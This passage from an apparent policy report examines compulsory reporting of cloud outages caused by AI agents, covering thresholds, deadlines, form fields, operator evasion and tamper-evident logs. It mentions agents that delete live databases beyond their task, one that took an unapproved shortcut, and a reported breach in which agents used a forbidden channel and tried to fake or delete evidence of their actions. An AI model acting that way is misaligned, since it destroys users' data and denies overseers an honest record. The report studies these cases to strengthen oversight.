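Laws that name a particular technology tend to become outdated, and can treat the same harm differently for no good reason. When Cloudflare's clean-up program cut off customers by mistake, they were harmed as much as if an AI agent had done it.

A duty limited to agents would also reward operators for denying the agent's role. If the provider in the test outage blamed excessive permissions, it might persuade itself that it had no agent-caused outage to report. An operator could call its agent "automation". Companies that investigated carefully and accepted that their agents had contributed would file the most reports and might look the least safe.

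In its 2024 comments on CIRCIA, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike objected to the part of CISA's definition that depends on how an attacker got in, because methods change over time. It argued that the outcome should determine whether a company has to report, "regardless of the means". CrowdStrike was discussing attackers, but its reasoning applies equally well to AI agents.

This objection is right about what triggers a report, but it doesn't apply to what the report contains. Operators already have to give information about causes under cause-neutral rules. Under NIS2 they must say whether they suspect a malicious act, and under DORA they must give the root causes. A question about agents would work the same way. The operator would have to report the outage whatever its answer, so it would gain much less by denying the agent's role. It might still want to avoid embarrassment, but answering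 a direct question falsely is much riskier than leaving something out of a general description.

### The number and cost of reports

Industry's main practical objection is that new duties produce too many reports. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed CIRCIA rule would apply to 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports by 2033. It estimated that the rule would cost $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government from 2023 to 2033, a total of $2.6 billion.

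Those figures come to about two reports for every three organisations over the whole period, and roughly $12,300 per report. But the cost per report is misleading, because writing reports is only the third-largest cost to industry. The largest would be becoming familiar with the rule, followed by preserving data and records. Every organisation that a rule covers has to pay to become familiar with it, even if it never has an incident.

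A separate duty to report agent-caused outages would impose that cost again, whereas an extra question would largely avoid it. Suppose answering the question takes two hours of staff time at €100 an hour. Financial companies reported 3,383 major incidents under DORA in 2025, so the total would be about €677,000 across the EU. It might be several times higher, because many banks would have to get the answer from a supplier, but it would still be small compared with the cost of a new reporting system.

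The estimates for CIRCIA could also be too low. Business Roundtable notes that CISA acknowledged "a great deal of uncertainty" about the number of reports. Business Roundtable expects far more than CISA does, partly because two of the four effects that make an incident reportable don't have to be "substantial" or "serious". It also points out that one failure at a service provider could lead many of its customers to file nearly identical reports. CrowdStrike warns that too many reports would create "noise" for analysts, and that small companies might have to take people off repair work to write them, which could make an incident worse.

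Duplication adds to the burden. Business Roundtable cites a federal review that found 52 cyber reporting requirements, in force or proposed, across 22 agencies. Each report can also lead to requests for documents, interviews and audits. Business Roundtable would prefer a single portal with common definitions, from which the government would pass each report to the agencies that need it. Such a portal would also make it easier to add a question about AI agents, because changing one form would cover every sector.

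These are strong objections to a broad new duty, but adding a question to an existing form doesn't increase the number of reports. It could also let analysts find the few outages that involve agents without reading thousands of descriptions.

### Exposed weaknesses and lawsuits

A detailed report can help an attacker. If a provider states that its agent can delete live databases after reading a support ticket, anyone who obtains the report could try to trigger a deletion by submitting a ticket. The risk grows when one agency holds thousands of such reports. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA has acknowledged this concern and is open to suggestions for requesting less information. The agent's name and its role in issuing the command that caused the outage are much less sensitive than a description of how to exploit it. An authority could ask for those first and request the technical details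 once the operator has fixed the problem.

Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them. CIRCIA keeps reports confidential and out of enforcement cases, and it protects companies from liability for submitting them. Filing a report also doesn't waive a company's legal privilege, which keeps its discussions with its lawyers confidential.

Congress extended the same protections to voluntary reports of cyber incidents that the rule doesn't cover. But an agent that acts within its authority may not have caused a "cyber incident", so a provider that voluntarily reported the test outage couldn't be sure of protection. Mascellino notes that a separate federal programme can protect the information from disclosure, though that is narrower than protection from liability. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the protections also cover accidental outages. That would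 be a much smaller step than creating a new duty to report, and companies would have little reason to oppose it.

All of these rules protect the report but not the conduct it describes. If the bank in the test outage sues its provider for the lost payments, it can't rely on the provider's report to CISA, but it can still use its own records and any evidence it obtains through the court. This limit seems right, because if reporting an outage cancelled the operator's liability, customers would bear the losses from the agent's mistakes. Protection should also depend on the report being honest. CISA's proposal already includes a warning that anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a report faces criminal penalties.

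### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US has had compulsory reporting for one kind of AI-controlled system since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems.

The order requires a company to report a crash that meets the other criteria if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Nobody has to decide whether the software caused the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver. The equivalent test for outages would be whether an agent had changed the affected service shortly before it failed, leaving the question of cause for later.

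The number of reports was manageable. NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems and 130 with automated driving systems. The data were also useful. In October 2024, after identifying four reported crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software that covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The crashes were spread across the country, and someone who knew of only one would probably not have seen a pattern.

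The data was less impressive. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, but NHTSA warned against comparing companies. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes only when customers complained. The figures also didn't show how far each company's cars had driven. Outage reports would have both problems. Operators with good logs would report more agent-caused outages, and nobody could calculate how often agents fail without knowing how many changes they make.

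Companies also filed incomplete reports. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A duty to report doesn't guarantee a full account, but it gives a regulator grounds to punish an incomplete one. A company that leaves an agent out of a voluntary post-mortem doesn't risk that punishment.

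NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and it stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. It also set a reporting threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes of automated vehicles. A regulator can therefore start with a broad reporting duty and narrow it once it knows which reports are useful. But the changes were part of a wider push to loosen the rules on automated vehicles, so they are weak evidence that the original order required too much.

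The comparison with cars fails in one important respect. A car usually has one driving system, and a crash happens at a definite moment. A large cloud provider may have hundreds of agents making changes all day, so at least one will have changed almost any service shortly before it failed. If agent activity were enough to require a report, providers would have to report nearly every outage. Agent activity works better as a question on a form that the operator has to file anyway because of the outage's effects.

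### Aviation's confidential reports

Supporters of voluntary reporting often point to aviation, where the US has collected confidential safety reports for 50 years. The scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines. Similarly, if an operator investigates an AI agent's mistake and tells only its own engineers, other operators don't get the warning.

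The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme, which became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have sent it more than two million reports of mistakes and hazards. Its staff remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

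Reporting also protects people from penalties. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The protection doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to people whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. This protection goes further than CIRCIA, which limits how regulators can use a report but doesn't waive the penalty for the violation itself.

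Aviation shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the recipient and get something in return. But it doesn't show that voluntary reporting can replace a duty, because US aircraft operators must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. NASA's confidential scheme deals mainly with the much larger number of events that don't result in an accident. NASA warns that these reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

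For AI agents, the equivalent would be compulsory reports of serious outages and confidential reports of near misses. The body that collects the near-miss reports should not be the one that fines operators. A national AI safety institute might collect them if it had enough engineers to read them.

The FAA's bargain would be difficult to copy, however. A pilot has a licence to lose, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable. An engineer who approved an AI agent's action usually has no licence and is more likely to worry about being fired or embarrassing the company. A regulator's promise to waive a penalty would do little to reassure that engineer, and a law that stopped employers from punishing people for reporting near misses would probably do more.

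## Setting the reporting threshold and deadline

A reporting threshold should depend mainly on how long an outage lasts and how many users lose the service, because an operator can estimate both within a day. Finding out what part an AI agent played often takes longer, so operators should be able to report that later. A lower threshold for agent-caused outages makes sense only where a small outage suggests that a much larger one could follow.

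### Measuring the effect

Duration is the easiest effect to measure, once the law defines when an outage starts and ends. Under the EU's rules for cloud providers (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), an outage starts when the disruption does. A provider that can't establish that moment uses the earlier of the time someone detected the outage and the time a log recorded it. The end can be ambiguous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's template for AI incidents includes an "end date", which could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For outages, the end should be the time when users could work normally again, since delayed payments can take a while to clear after a database is back.

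A rule needs to measure how many people lost the service as well as how long the outage lasted. On duration alone, a 13-hour failure of a billing tool would count as far worse than a 20-minute failure of a national payment system. Cloud providers can count their own customers but often can't see how many people those customers serve, according to ECSO's *NIS2 Implementation Workshop Incident Reporting Voice of Industry* (2024). Providers should therefore count their own customers and leave customers such as banks to count their clients. A provider's count should include every customer who could have used the service during the outage, much as the FCC counts telephone users "potentially affected". Otherwise Amazon could argue that the Cost Explorer outage affected nobody, because no customer asked about it.

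A sliding scale can combine an outage's duration with the number of users it affects. ENISA's *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (2021) contains one for telecoms, which national authorities use to choose which outages to include in annual summaries.

| Outage lasts more than | And affects more than | Percentage × hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% of users | 15 |
| 2 hours | 10% | 20 |
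| 4 hours | 5% | 20 |
| 6 hours | 2% | 12 |
| 8 hours | 1% | 8 |

The test outage affected 4% of users, so on this scale it would have had to last more than six hours, not three. The last column shows that the scale gives extra weight to long outages.

A simpler method is to multiply the number of affected users by the hours they lose service, as the FCC does with minutes. In the test outage, 60,000 users lost service for three hours, or 180,000 user-hours. An engineer can calculate this while the service is still down. But an 11-minute outage affecting a million people gives about the same figure, so the rule also needs a minimum duration.

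None of these figures measures how important the service was. The NIS Cooperation Group, through which EU governments coordinate on cybersecurity, lists other sectors' dependence on the service as a separate measure of an incident's effect. A rule could require a report whenever an outage stops a critical service, such as payments or emergency calls, even if it affects few of the provider's customers. A provider may not know what its customers use a database for, so it should have to count only the critical services they have told it about.

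Financial loss works less well as the main measure, because compensation claims can take weeks to arrive. DIGITALEUROPE's *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024) suggests setting the financial threshold as a percentage of turnover. For a cloud company with €10 billion in turnover, even 1% would be €100 million, so it would almost never have to report an incident because of financial loss. DIGITALEUROPE's other suggestion, to require reports only for incidents that meet at least two criteria, is more useful. Requiring both a minimum duration and a minimum number of user-hours would filter out many trivial events.

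### Criteria for international escalation

The most detailed work on thresholds for AI incidents addresses a different decision. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs a response from several countries. An assessor works through them in order:

1. **AI's role.** Did AI help cause the incident? The assessor records high, medium or low confidence, and a doubtful case stays in the process while people gather evidence.
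2. **Scope.** Does the law exclude the field, as some laws exclude defence? The framework itself excludes none.
3. **Emergencies.** Has AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a system? If so, the assessor escalates at once.
4. **Patterns.** Do recent incidents share a root cause? If so, the assessor adds up their harm.
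5. **Severity.** Has any kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? If so, the assessor escalates.
6. **Spread.** Has the harm crossed borders, or could it?
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible harm in one country affect others?
8. **Near misses.** Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems may share? If so, the assessor sends an alert.

To derive the criteria, Gomez and colleagues reviewed how fields such as public health, nuclear safety and finance classify severe incidents, how people currently monitor AI incidents, and what the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require. They kept criteria that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and could work with the information available at the time. They then built the flowchart, leaving the threshold values adjustable so that countries could choose how much risk to accept, and tested it on ten real incidents and some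 invented variations. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

The framework doesn't transfer directly to outages. In the test outage, AI's role is clear, none of the emergencies applies, and the harm is probably level 3, "substantial". But under the sixth criterion, confirmed harm in two countries is enough for escalation. The 60,000 users of an EU cloud region probably include people in several countries, so an assessor who followed the flowchart literally would seek an international response to a three-hour database failure. That can't be the intention, because cloud outages routinely cross borders and Gomez and colleagues were mainly concerned with threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

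Their treatment of permanence is more useful. They divide recovery into four steps: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring whatever society has lost, such as trust. For each step, the assessor estimates the irreversible share of the damage, from 0 to 1, starting with the worst case that fits the evidence. In the test outage, the final figure for technical damage is 0 because the provider recovered everything. An hour in, with the database gone and the backups unchecked, the worst case would have been close to 1. A reporting rule based on the final figure would not reflect how serious the outage looked when a warning was most useful.

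The tests also showed two common faults in reporting rules that matter for outages: rules that consider incidents one at a time miss patterns, and legal wording can be hard to apply under time pressure. For example, it is unclear whether "completely unavailable" in the NIS2 rules covers a regional failure. A limit in user-hours is easier to apply because an engineer can calculate whether an outage exceeds it.

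### When an agent's involvement should lower the limit

An agent's involvement alone is a weak reason for a lower reporting threshold. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but collections of incidents can't confirm or refute the claim, because they don't record how many changes agents make without trouble. The case for a lower threshold is stronger when an outage reveals a danger much larger than its actual effect.

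An irreversible action is the clearest example. If an agent deletes a live database and a backup restores it in 40 minutes, the outage is small only because the backup worked. At an operator without a working backup, the same command might destroy years of records. The law could define an irreversible action as a command that no other command can simply undo. Operators could then classify a command from the log without predicting the damage.

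Regulators also have good reason to require a report when an agent exceeds its instructions. If an agent changes a live system after its operator told it to use only test systems, the operator's limits don't work, and the next change could be worse. But instructions to agents are often vague, so only breaches of explicit limits should count. Repeated outages are another good reason, and they are easier to establish. A second outage with the same apparent cause within six months suggests that the operator didn't fix the problem the first time.

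The lack of human approval is a weaker reason for a lower limit. An operator could avoid the lower limit by having an engineer approve changes without careful review, and unapproved changes will become routine as agents take over more maintenance. It would be better to record on the reporting form whether a person approved the change than to use approval to decide which limit applies.

Wide use of the same model matters a great deal to a regulator, but an operator can't tell how many others have given the same agent the same permissions. So if the regulator received several similar reports about one product, it could temporarily lower the reporting threshold for every operator using it.

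### Near misses

Reports of near misses should stay voluntary, with one exception. Some researchers want compulsory reports of all AI incidents and near misses, however minor, but Sidhu and colleagues describe disagreement about this. For operations agents, such a rule could require a report every time an engineer refused a bad command. A team that refused one dangerous command a week from each of its 20 agents would file more than 1,000 reports a year, and might reasonably respond by recording fewer refusals.

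Defining which near misses matter is also hard. Gomez and colleagues distinguish harm averted by a working control from harm averted by chance. A refused command shows that the approval step works. If an engineer happens to notice a deletion ten minutes before it becomes permanent, the operator has a serious problem. The second kind is more worth reporting, but operators would often disagree about which kind they had experienced.

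The exception should be that when an outage does become reportable, the operator must also list earlier near misses with the same apparent cause, since Gomez and colleagues' test for patterns counts near misses as well as incidents. Operators would have to keep a record of near misses but would send only those that preceded a reportable outage with the same apparent cause. ENISA's reporting tool already has a field for consequences that an incident "was capable of causing", which could hold this information.

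### Who should report

The operator should report the outage because it usually learns of the failure first and has the agent's log. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend basing escalation points on who can observe what, and when. But the operator can't rely on automatic monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

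Putting the duty on operators would also fit existing law. Schwab and colleagues found that binding AI duties in the 20 jurisdictions they studied mostly fall on organisations that use, buy or distribute AI, because regulators already supervised those organisations for other reasons.

The developer still needs to hear about the outage because it may be the only company able to fix the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the AI Act provides for such notice with high-risk systems. An outage rule could require the operator to notify the agent's seller and the model's developer within 72 hours, without delaying the report to the regulator.

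The developer could then have a separate duty to report patterns, for example when three operators tell it of the same failure within a set period. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents over about 30 days if they share a technical cause, such as the same model, and about 90 days if similar behaviour appears in different models. For outages, 30 days looks too short. In the earlier example, 200 operators each have a 1% chance a month of losing a live service to the same agent. If the failures are independent, the chance of three or more is about 32% in one month and about 94% in three months.

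### Three candidate rules

The choices above lead to three possible rules. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need to adjust them for its own market.

- **Effect-only rule.** An operator reports any outage, whatever the cause, that lasts at least 2 hours and either costs 100,000 user-hours or stops a critical service.
- **Two-tier rule.** The effect-only rule applies to every outage. For an agent-caused outage, the limits fall to 30 minutes and either 10,000 user-hours or a stopped critical service, if the agent's action was irreversible, broke an explicit instruction or repeated a failure from the previous six months.
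- **Agent-only rule.** An operator reports every agent action that takes down a live service, or would have done so if nobody had reversed it. There is no minimum effect, and other causes don't count.

Of the five cases below, the test outage and two new ones are invented. In the reversed deletion, an agent deletes a live database, but the system holds deletions for 48 hours and an engineer cancels this one before any user notices. In the patching failure, a bank's staff rush out a fix for a security flaw that AI found, and 50,000 customers lose access for three hours, a total of 150,000 user-hours.

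| Case | Effect-only rule | Two-tier rule | Agent-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage (13 hours) | Caught only if about 7,700 customers could have used the tool | Caught if about 770 could have | Caught |
| Amazon retail outage (6 hours) | Caught, if the law covers online shops | Caught, on the same condition | Missed: no agent is known to have made the change |
| Test outage (3 hours) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
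| Reversed deletion | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Patching failure (3 hours) | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Amazon hasn't published the number of customers affected by the Kiro outage, but a whole cloud region almost certainly has more than 770. Deleting an environment also counts as irreversible under the definition above, so the two-tier rule would very probably cover the outage. The retail outage would reach 100,000 user-hours if it affected about 16,700 shoppers, a number Amazon's site would easily exceed. Under either of the rules that cover the retail outage, the regulator could ask whether it was the one that involved bad advice from an AI tool.

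Both rules require the provider to report the test outage, and they would differ only if it were shorter. If the provider had restored the database in 45 minutes, the outage would have totaled 45,000 user-hours, and only the two-tier rule would have required a report.

The agent-only rule is the worst of the three. It covers the reversed deletion, but it also requires a report when an agent restarts a small service for ten seconds. It excludes two large outages because people made the changes. An operator could also avoid reporting by denying that the agent was responsible.

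The choice between the other two rules is closer. Under the two-tier rule, a 45-minute outage might be reportable if an agent deleted the database but not if an engineer did, even though the harm is the same. The rule also gives operators a reason to deny an agent's role in short outages, though not in long ones. But it would show regulators the small failures that might precede a large one. A country without any general reporting duty on cloud providers, such as the US, should start with the effect-only rule and a question about agents. It could then try the lower tier for two or three years and drop it if regulators learned little from the extra reports.

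### How the duration limit changes the number of reports

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 outages a year last at least 30 minutes and are large enough to pass every other limit. Suppose also that this number halves each time the minimum duration doubles, so 500 last at least an hour and 250 last at least two. Finally, assume that agents cause 10% of outages of every duration, and that all of those have a feature that triggers the lower limit.

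| Duration limit | Reports a year | Agent-caused outages reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours for all outages | 250 | 25 |
| 1 hour for all outages | 500 | 50 |
| 30 minutes for all outages | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 hours, or 30 minutes if agent-caused | 325 | 100 |

Lowering the limit from two hours to 30 minutes for everyone quadruples the number of reports. The two-tier version covers the same 100 agent-caused outages with 675 fewer reports. Its limit on user-hours is also lower, so it would bring in some smaller agent-caused outages that this calculation leaves out.

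The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If long outages are rarer, with each doubling of duration cutting their number by two-thirds, only about 111 last two hours and the number of reports rises ninefold. The advantage of the two-tier rule also shrinks as agents do more of the work. If agents caused half of all outages, the rule would produce 625 reports, and the lower limit would start to become the norm.

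### A staged deadline for the cause

An operator can report that a service is down long before it can explain an agent's role. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent incident unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, commands and uses of stored memory, and that the systems involved may have clocks that disagree. Requiring the full cause on the first day would lead operators to guess, while allowing a month for everything would delay warnings to other operators.

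The law could set separate deadlines for the effect and the agent's role:

| Deadline | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after it is reasonably certain the outage qualifies | The effect, and whether an agent was involved: yes, no or not yet known |
| 72 hours after the same moment | Whether an agent executed the command, with high, medium or low confidence |
| One month after the 72-hour report | The agent's part in the chain of causes |
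| 72 hours after any later discovery | A correction |

The first question about the agent should offer a fixed set of answers, including "not yet known", which an engineer can tick quickly during a repair. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance can produce uninformative reports.

Suppose the provider in the test outage becomes certain at 11:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027. By 11:00 on Tuesday, it reports the effect and answers "not yet known". By 11:00 on Thursday, it answers "no", with medium confidence, because the log shows an engineer's name. At 09:00 on Monday, March 8, the engineer's session record shows that an agent was using the engineer's account. The provider has until 09:00 on Thursday, March 11 to correct the report. It shouldn't face a penalty for answering "no" if it checked the log honestly.

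Under the lower tier of the two-tier rule, an operator may not know that it has to report a 45-minute outage until it knows an agent was involved. If the deadline started only with that discovery, an operator could avoid reporting by never investigating. Within 72 hours of any outage that passes the lower limits for duration and effect, the operator should therefore have to check whether an agent was involved. Operators that are unsure could report early and withdraw the report later, as the FCC's outage system already allows.

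Operators should also have to keep the logs for every outage they report until the regulator closes the case. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly.

### Preventing evasion

An operator could avoid a duration limit by treating one outage as several. Suppose an agent keeps restarting a database, causing three 25-minute failures in one morning that each affect 60,000 customers. No single failure reaches 30 minutes, but together they last 75 minutes and total 75,000 lost user-hours, well over the lower limits of the two-tier rule. The law should require operators to add together failures that have the same apparent cause and start within 24 hours of each other, even if they occur in different regions.

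For outages further apart, the six-month period in NIS2 and DORA is better than Gomez and colleagues' shorter ones. Two outages four months apart would count as unrelated under a 30-day or 90-day limit, even if the same agent made the same mistake both times. Shorter periods make sense when someone has to match reports from many companies, but an operator has all its own records.

A different remedy is needed when a company blames an outage on "user error". Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to a "misconfigured role", and if a reporting form had asked only for the root cause, Amazon could have left out the agent. The form should also ask whether an agent executed a command without which the outage would not have happened. Amazon could then answer yes and still attribute the outage to the permissions.

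Even that question has a weakness, because Kiro was using an engineer's permissions. If the log shows only the engineer's name, the operator can say it has no record of an agent acting. The law should therefore require agents to use their own identities on live systems. An operator that can't tell whether a person or an agent issued the command should have to answer "not ruled out" and apply the lower limit, so poor records would lead to more reports.

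Other tactics have simpler remedies:

| Tactic | Rule that would counter it |
|---|---|
| Calling the agent "automation" | Define an agent as software that chooses its own commands instead of following a fixed script |
| Adding a token approval | Count commands that an agent executes after a person clicks Approve |
| Answering "not yet known" indefinitely | After a month, treat the answer as "not ruled out" |
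| Announcing "maintenance" a minute beforehand | Exempt only work that customers heard about at least 24 hours earlier |
| Counting only customers who complained | Count everyone who could have used the service |

Treating doubtful cases as possible agent failures would make agents look less reliable than they are. Published statistics should therefore separate outages where the operator confirmed that an agent contributed from those where the operator couldn't rule it out.

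## What a report should contain and how AI overseers could use it

An operator can report an agent's mistake on regulators' current forms, but it will usually end up in the same category as a mistake by a person or a script. About a dozen extra fields would fix that. Getting the answers to the people who oversee AI is harder, because outage reports go to cybersecurity and financial authorities, and few laws require those authorities to pass them on.

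### Where an agent's mistake fits on today's forms

The European Union's template for DORA reports has the most detailed list of causes, but AI does not appear in any of them. In its final report, a bank picks one or more of five broad root causes, then chooses from 28 detailed ones and, for some of those, from a further 18.

For the test outage, the bank would tick "external event" and then "third-party failures", because the fault lay with its cloud provider. That is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if a fire had destroyed the provider's building. If the bank had run the agent itself, it would have had at least four defensible choices:

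- a failure of change management, because nobody checked the deletion;
- a failure of identity and access management, because the agent had too many rights;
- a software configuration fault, because someone had chosen the wrong settings;
- a human mistake by whoever chose them.

The template allows several answers, so the bank could tick all four. The outage would then count as a process failure, a system failure and a human error, but the statistics wouldn't show that an agent was involved.

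A candid bank would mention the agent in the open field on the sequence of events. Another field asks for the names and, where available, versions of the infrastructure components affected by the incident. Because the agent caused the incident rather than being affected by it, a bank could give the version of its database but omit the agent's.

| Form | Main categories | Where the agent's mistake would go |
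|---|---|---|
| DORA template | Malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error, external event | Any of the last four, depending on who ran the agent |
| EU taxonomy for NIS and telecom incidents | Malicious actions, system failures, human errors, natural phenomena, third-party failures | System failure, human error or third-party failure |
| CISA's form (2024 questions) | Malware, hacking, social engineering, misuse of assets, physical actions, environmental factors, human or technology errors | Human or technology errors |

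The attack categories on CISA's November 2026 form don't fit an agent's mistake. But DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* reproduces an earlier set of questions for the form, dated August 2024, which also had a category for "human (or technology) errors". That category's 14 options include misconfiguration, maintenance error and malfunction, and an agent that deletes the wrong database could fit all three. If CISA kept the category, an operator can record the mistake there, but still has no way to show that an agent made it. The 2024 questions also list "unapproved workaround or shortcut" under misuse of assets. This describes the PocketOS agent's behavior rather well, although CISA evidently wrote it with employees in mind.

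Standard wording lets an authority compare reports. CISA's new form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can tell when attacks on different organisations belong to the same campaign, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). These forms have no equivalent vocabulary for agents' mistakes. One operator might write "automation fault" and another "copilot error" about the same product, and an analyst would have little reason to connect the two reports.

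CISA estimates that its form takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information, which leaves some room for more questions. Mascellino notes that the agency hasn't said whether it will use the same form for compulsory reports under CIRCIA. If it does, a question CISA adds now about AI agents would also be part of those reports.

### The fields a useful report needs

An operator that answers "yes" or "not ruled out" to the question about an agent's involvement should fill in a short extra section. The existing form already covers the outage's length, number of users and cost. The table gives the reason for each additional field and a sample entry for the test outage, with some invented details. In this version, the agent was working through an engineer's account.

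| Field | Why an authority needs it | Sample report for the test outage |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and version | To link reports, since a fault may exist in only one version | Developer A, Model B, February 2027 version |
| Product and builder | The same model can behave differently in different products | Operations agent from Company C, version 3.2 |
| Identity and permissions | To separate excessive rights from a bad decision | Engineer's account, which could delete any database in the region. The task needed only restart rights. |
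| Instruction, quoted exactly | To show whether the agent exceeded its task | "Fix the replication errors on this database." |
| Material the agent read | To reveal planted or outdated instructions | Monitoring data and a repair guide for test systems. No sign of an attack. |
| Actions and times | To establish what took the service down | 10:00: deleted the live service. 10:01: began recreating it. |
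| Approval required and obtained | To show whether human oversight worked | One approval required. None obtained, because the engineer's account was exempt. |
| Safeguards that failed | To tell other operators what to check | Deletion protection was off. Deletions took effect at once. |
| Detection | To show how long the agent could have continued | Monitoring alarm at 10:04. The agent had marked its task complete. |
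| Reversal | To show how close the damage came to being permanent | Engineers suspended the agent at 10:15 and restored a backup by 13:00. No data lost. |
| Likely result without the agent | To test whether its action was necessary for the outage | No outage. The written procedure for live systems calls for a restart. |
| Earlier near misses | To reveal a repeated fault | In January, an engineer refused a similar deletion. |
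| Confidence and corrections | To keep guesses out of the statistics | High. Corrects the answer "no" given on March 4. |

Another operator would learn much more from this sample than from "access rights set too broadly". That operator could check whether its own agent can read repair guides for test systems while working on live ones, and whether any engineers' accounts are exempt from approval.

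The approval field has two parts because an operator's policy and its practice may differ. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the September 2026 paper by Pustozerova and colleagues on reporting incidents with agents, makes the same distinction for autonomy in general, proposing to record both how much the design allowed and how much the agent actually had at the time. It proposes the same for tools and points out that Android apps often request more permissions than they use. For outages, unused permissions are worth reporting too, because an operator can remove them without affecting the agent's work.

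Some operators won't be able to complete the first field. A company that buys an agent may not know which model it runs on, and the seller may switch models without telling customers. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and the authority could ask the seller. If many operators answered "unknown", that would be a good reason to require sellers to disclose the model.

### How much of the agent's record to collect

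Pustozerova and colleagues would collect far more than this. They drew on contributions from 23 experts to list what a report might need. The list includes every message between the agent and its user, all the text the model produced while reasoning, all the data the agent read or changed, and each tool it used, with the exact request and response. If several agents worked together, the report would also cover their messages to each other and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task.

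They designed the list for attacks on agents, though they note that the description of the agent could also be used for accidents. Attacks justify collecting this much information because a malicious instruction may sit in an agent's memory for weeks, or exist only briefly and leave no trace. An ordinary mistake usually needs much less explanation, but an operator can't tell at first which kind of incident it has, so it should keep the full record and send the short form. The authority can then ask for more.

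The paper is a proposal based on expert opinion, and nobody has yet tried the list on real reports. It also leaves several questions open that affect outages:

- **What should be compulsory?** Too many required fields could overload the people repairing the service.
- **How far back should the record go?** An agent may act today on something it stored months ago.
- **How should the log describe an action?** It may show a click at a certain point on a screen, when the investigator needs to know that the click meant "approve".
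- **What if no single part failed?** One agent might label a database as unused, and another might delete unused databases. Each would have done its job, and the form would need to name both.
- **Does the fault exist elsewhere?** One operator's report can't establish whether other systems share the weakness.

A regulator could start before researchers settle all of these questions. The fields in the table would be a reasonable compulsory minimum. The record could begin when the agent received its task and include anything the agent retrieved from memory. The model's reasoning should stay optional, because developers often give customers only a summary of it and an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence.

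### Records that nobody can quietly change

A detailed log is of little use if someone can edit it after the outage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a way to detect such changes. The idea came partly from the Hugging Face breach, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to use. Investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence of their actions.

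In the test outage, when the agent sends the deletion command, the provider's system would record it in a fixed format. Software would then compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one character of the record would change the hash, which is why the format must always put the same facts in the same order. The system would send the hash, but not the record, to a service outside the provider's control. Months later, an investigator could compute the hash of the log that the provider hands over and compare it with the stored one. If someone had replaced the agent's name with an engineer's, the hashes would differ.

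Brömme would store the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite, but accepts that a trusted timestamping service could also work. An operator with millions of events could combine many hashes into one and still prove each record separately. It could also choose which events to protect individually, such as approvals, permission changes and commands sent to outside systems.

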